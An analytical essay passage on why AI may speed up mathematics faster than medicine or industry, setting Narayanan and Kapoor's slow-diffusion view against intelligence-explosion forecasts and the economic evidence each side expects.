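A computer can check a mathematical proof in Lean quickly and without mistakes, so an AI system can be useful in mathematics even if most of its proofs are wrong. If one proof in a thousand is right and each check takes a minute, a single computer can check all thousand in under 17 hours. Testing a thousand new drugs in one-year trials, ten at a time, might take a century.

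Easy checking also helps before the search begins, because models learn fastest where a program can mark their answers. AI has recently made checking even easier by translating ordinary proofs into a form that computers can read. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes this as changing mathematics. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but the statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

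Most work is less like this. A chemist has to make a compound to find out if it works, and an engineer has to wait to see whether a bridge material cracks. AI can still help by proposing better experiments, so that fewer fail. In the example above, if one idea in ten were right instead of one in a thousand, the drug researchers could expect a success in their first year. So the gap between mathematics and medicine may narrow as AI gets better at proposing experiments, even if trials never get shorter.

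A second advantage of mathematics is that nobody has to adopt a theorem. It is established once someone proves it, whereas a new drug or a new way of running a factory still needs regulatory approval and retrained staff.

### The speed of institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general argument on delays of this kind. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Laboratories may invent very quickly, but hospitals, courts and companies change slowly, and deliberately so where mistakes are dangerous.

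Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which also required new skills and new management. This took about 40 years, although the motors worked from the start.

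The 2026 figures fit their argument well. AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet most firms hardly use it. But the figures would look much the same if an intelligence explosion had just begun inside a few companies. One reader of Nordhaus made this objection in an online discussion with the same title as his paper, arguing that AI that speeds up its own development would not show up in economic data until after it had crossed the threshold.

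Arithmetic supports the objection. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, which at an annual rate is about 0.2 percent of US GDP. If a breakthrough doubled that revenue, the direct effect on growth would be smaller than the usual revisions to a quarterly estimate. Official productivity figures also come out more than a month after the quarter ends. If AI research fit years of progress into months, much of the explosion could be over before the statistics for its first quarter were published.

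AI companies can also avoid most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A laboratory that builds a better research assistant can give it to its own staff the same day, with no customers to persuade. So although slow diffusion is a strong argument against rapid change in the economy, it is a weak one against an explosion in AI research, which is limited by computing power and the difficulty of finding new ideas.

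But if economic data can't reveal the early stages of an explosion, believers can't cite a strong quarter such as the last one as evidence for it either. The objection also doesn't help Kurzweil, who claims that technology as a whole has been accelerating for centuries. An acceleration that old should have shown up in the productivity figures by now.

### What each side expects

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, economic statistics will look fairly ordinary for the next few years. Productivity growth might rise by a few tenths of a percentage point as firms learn to use AI, with the largest gains in software and other work where errors do little harm. Furman also expects a modest effect from the buildout, which he estimates will have raised GDP by about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028 if spending levels off, or 0.7 percent if it keeps growing. Neither estimate includes productivity gains.

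People who expect an intelligence explosion predict that the first unusual figures will come from the AI laboratories. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. The economic effects after that would depend on how much physical work machines can do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all production, including making more machines. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that a long record of steady growth doesn't rule this out. No technology in that record could replace human workers in general.

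Both sides could be right until about 2028, since laboratories could have superhuman AI researchers while productivity elsewhere grew by 2 or 3 percent a year. They disagree about what happens after that. If superhuman AI researchers existed for five years and output per hour still grew at its usual rate, institutions would have slowed AI's effects as much as Narayanan and Kapoor believe they do. If growth instead passed 5 percent and kept rising for several years, and this was not a recovery from a recession, Narayanan and Kapoor would have badly underestimated how quickly AI can change the organisations that use it.
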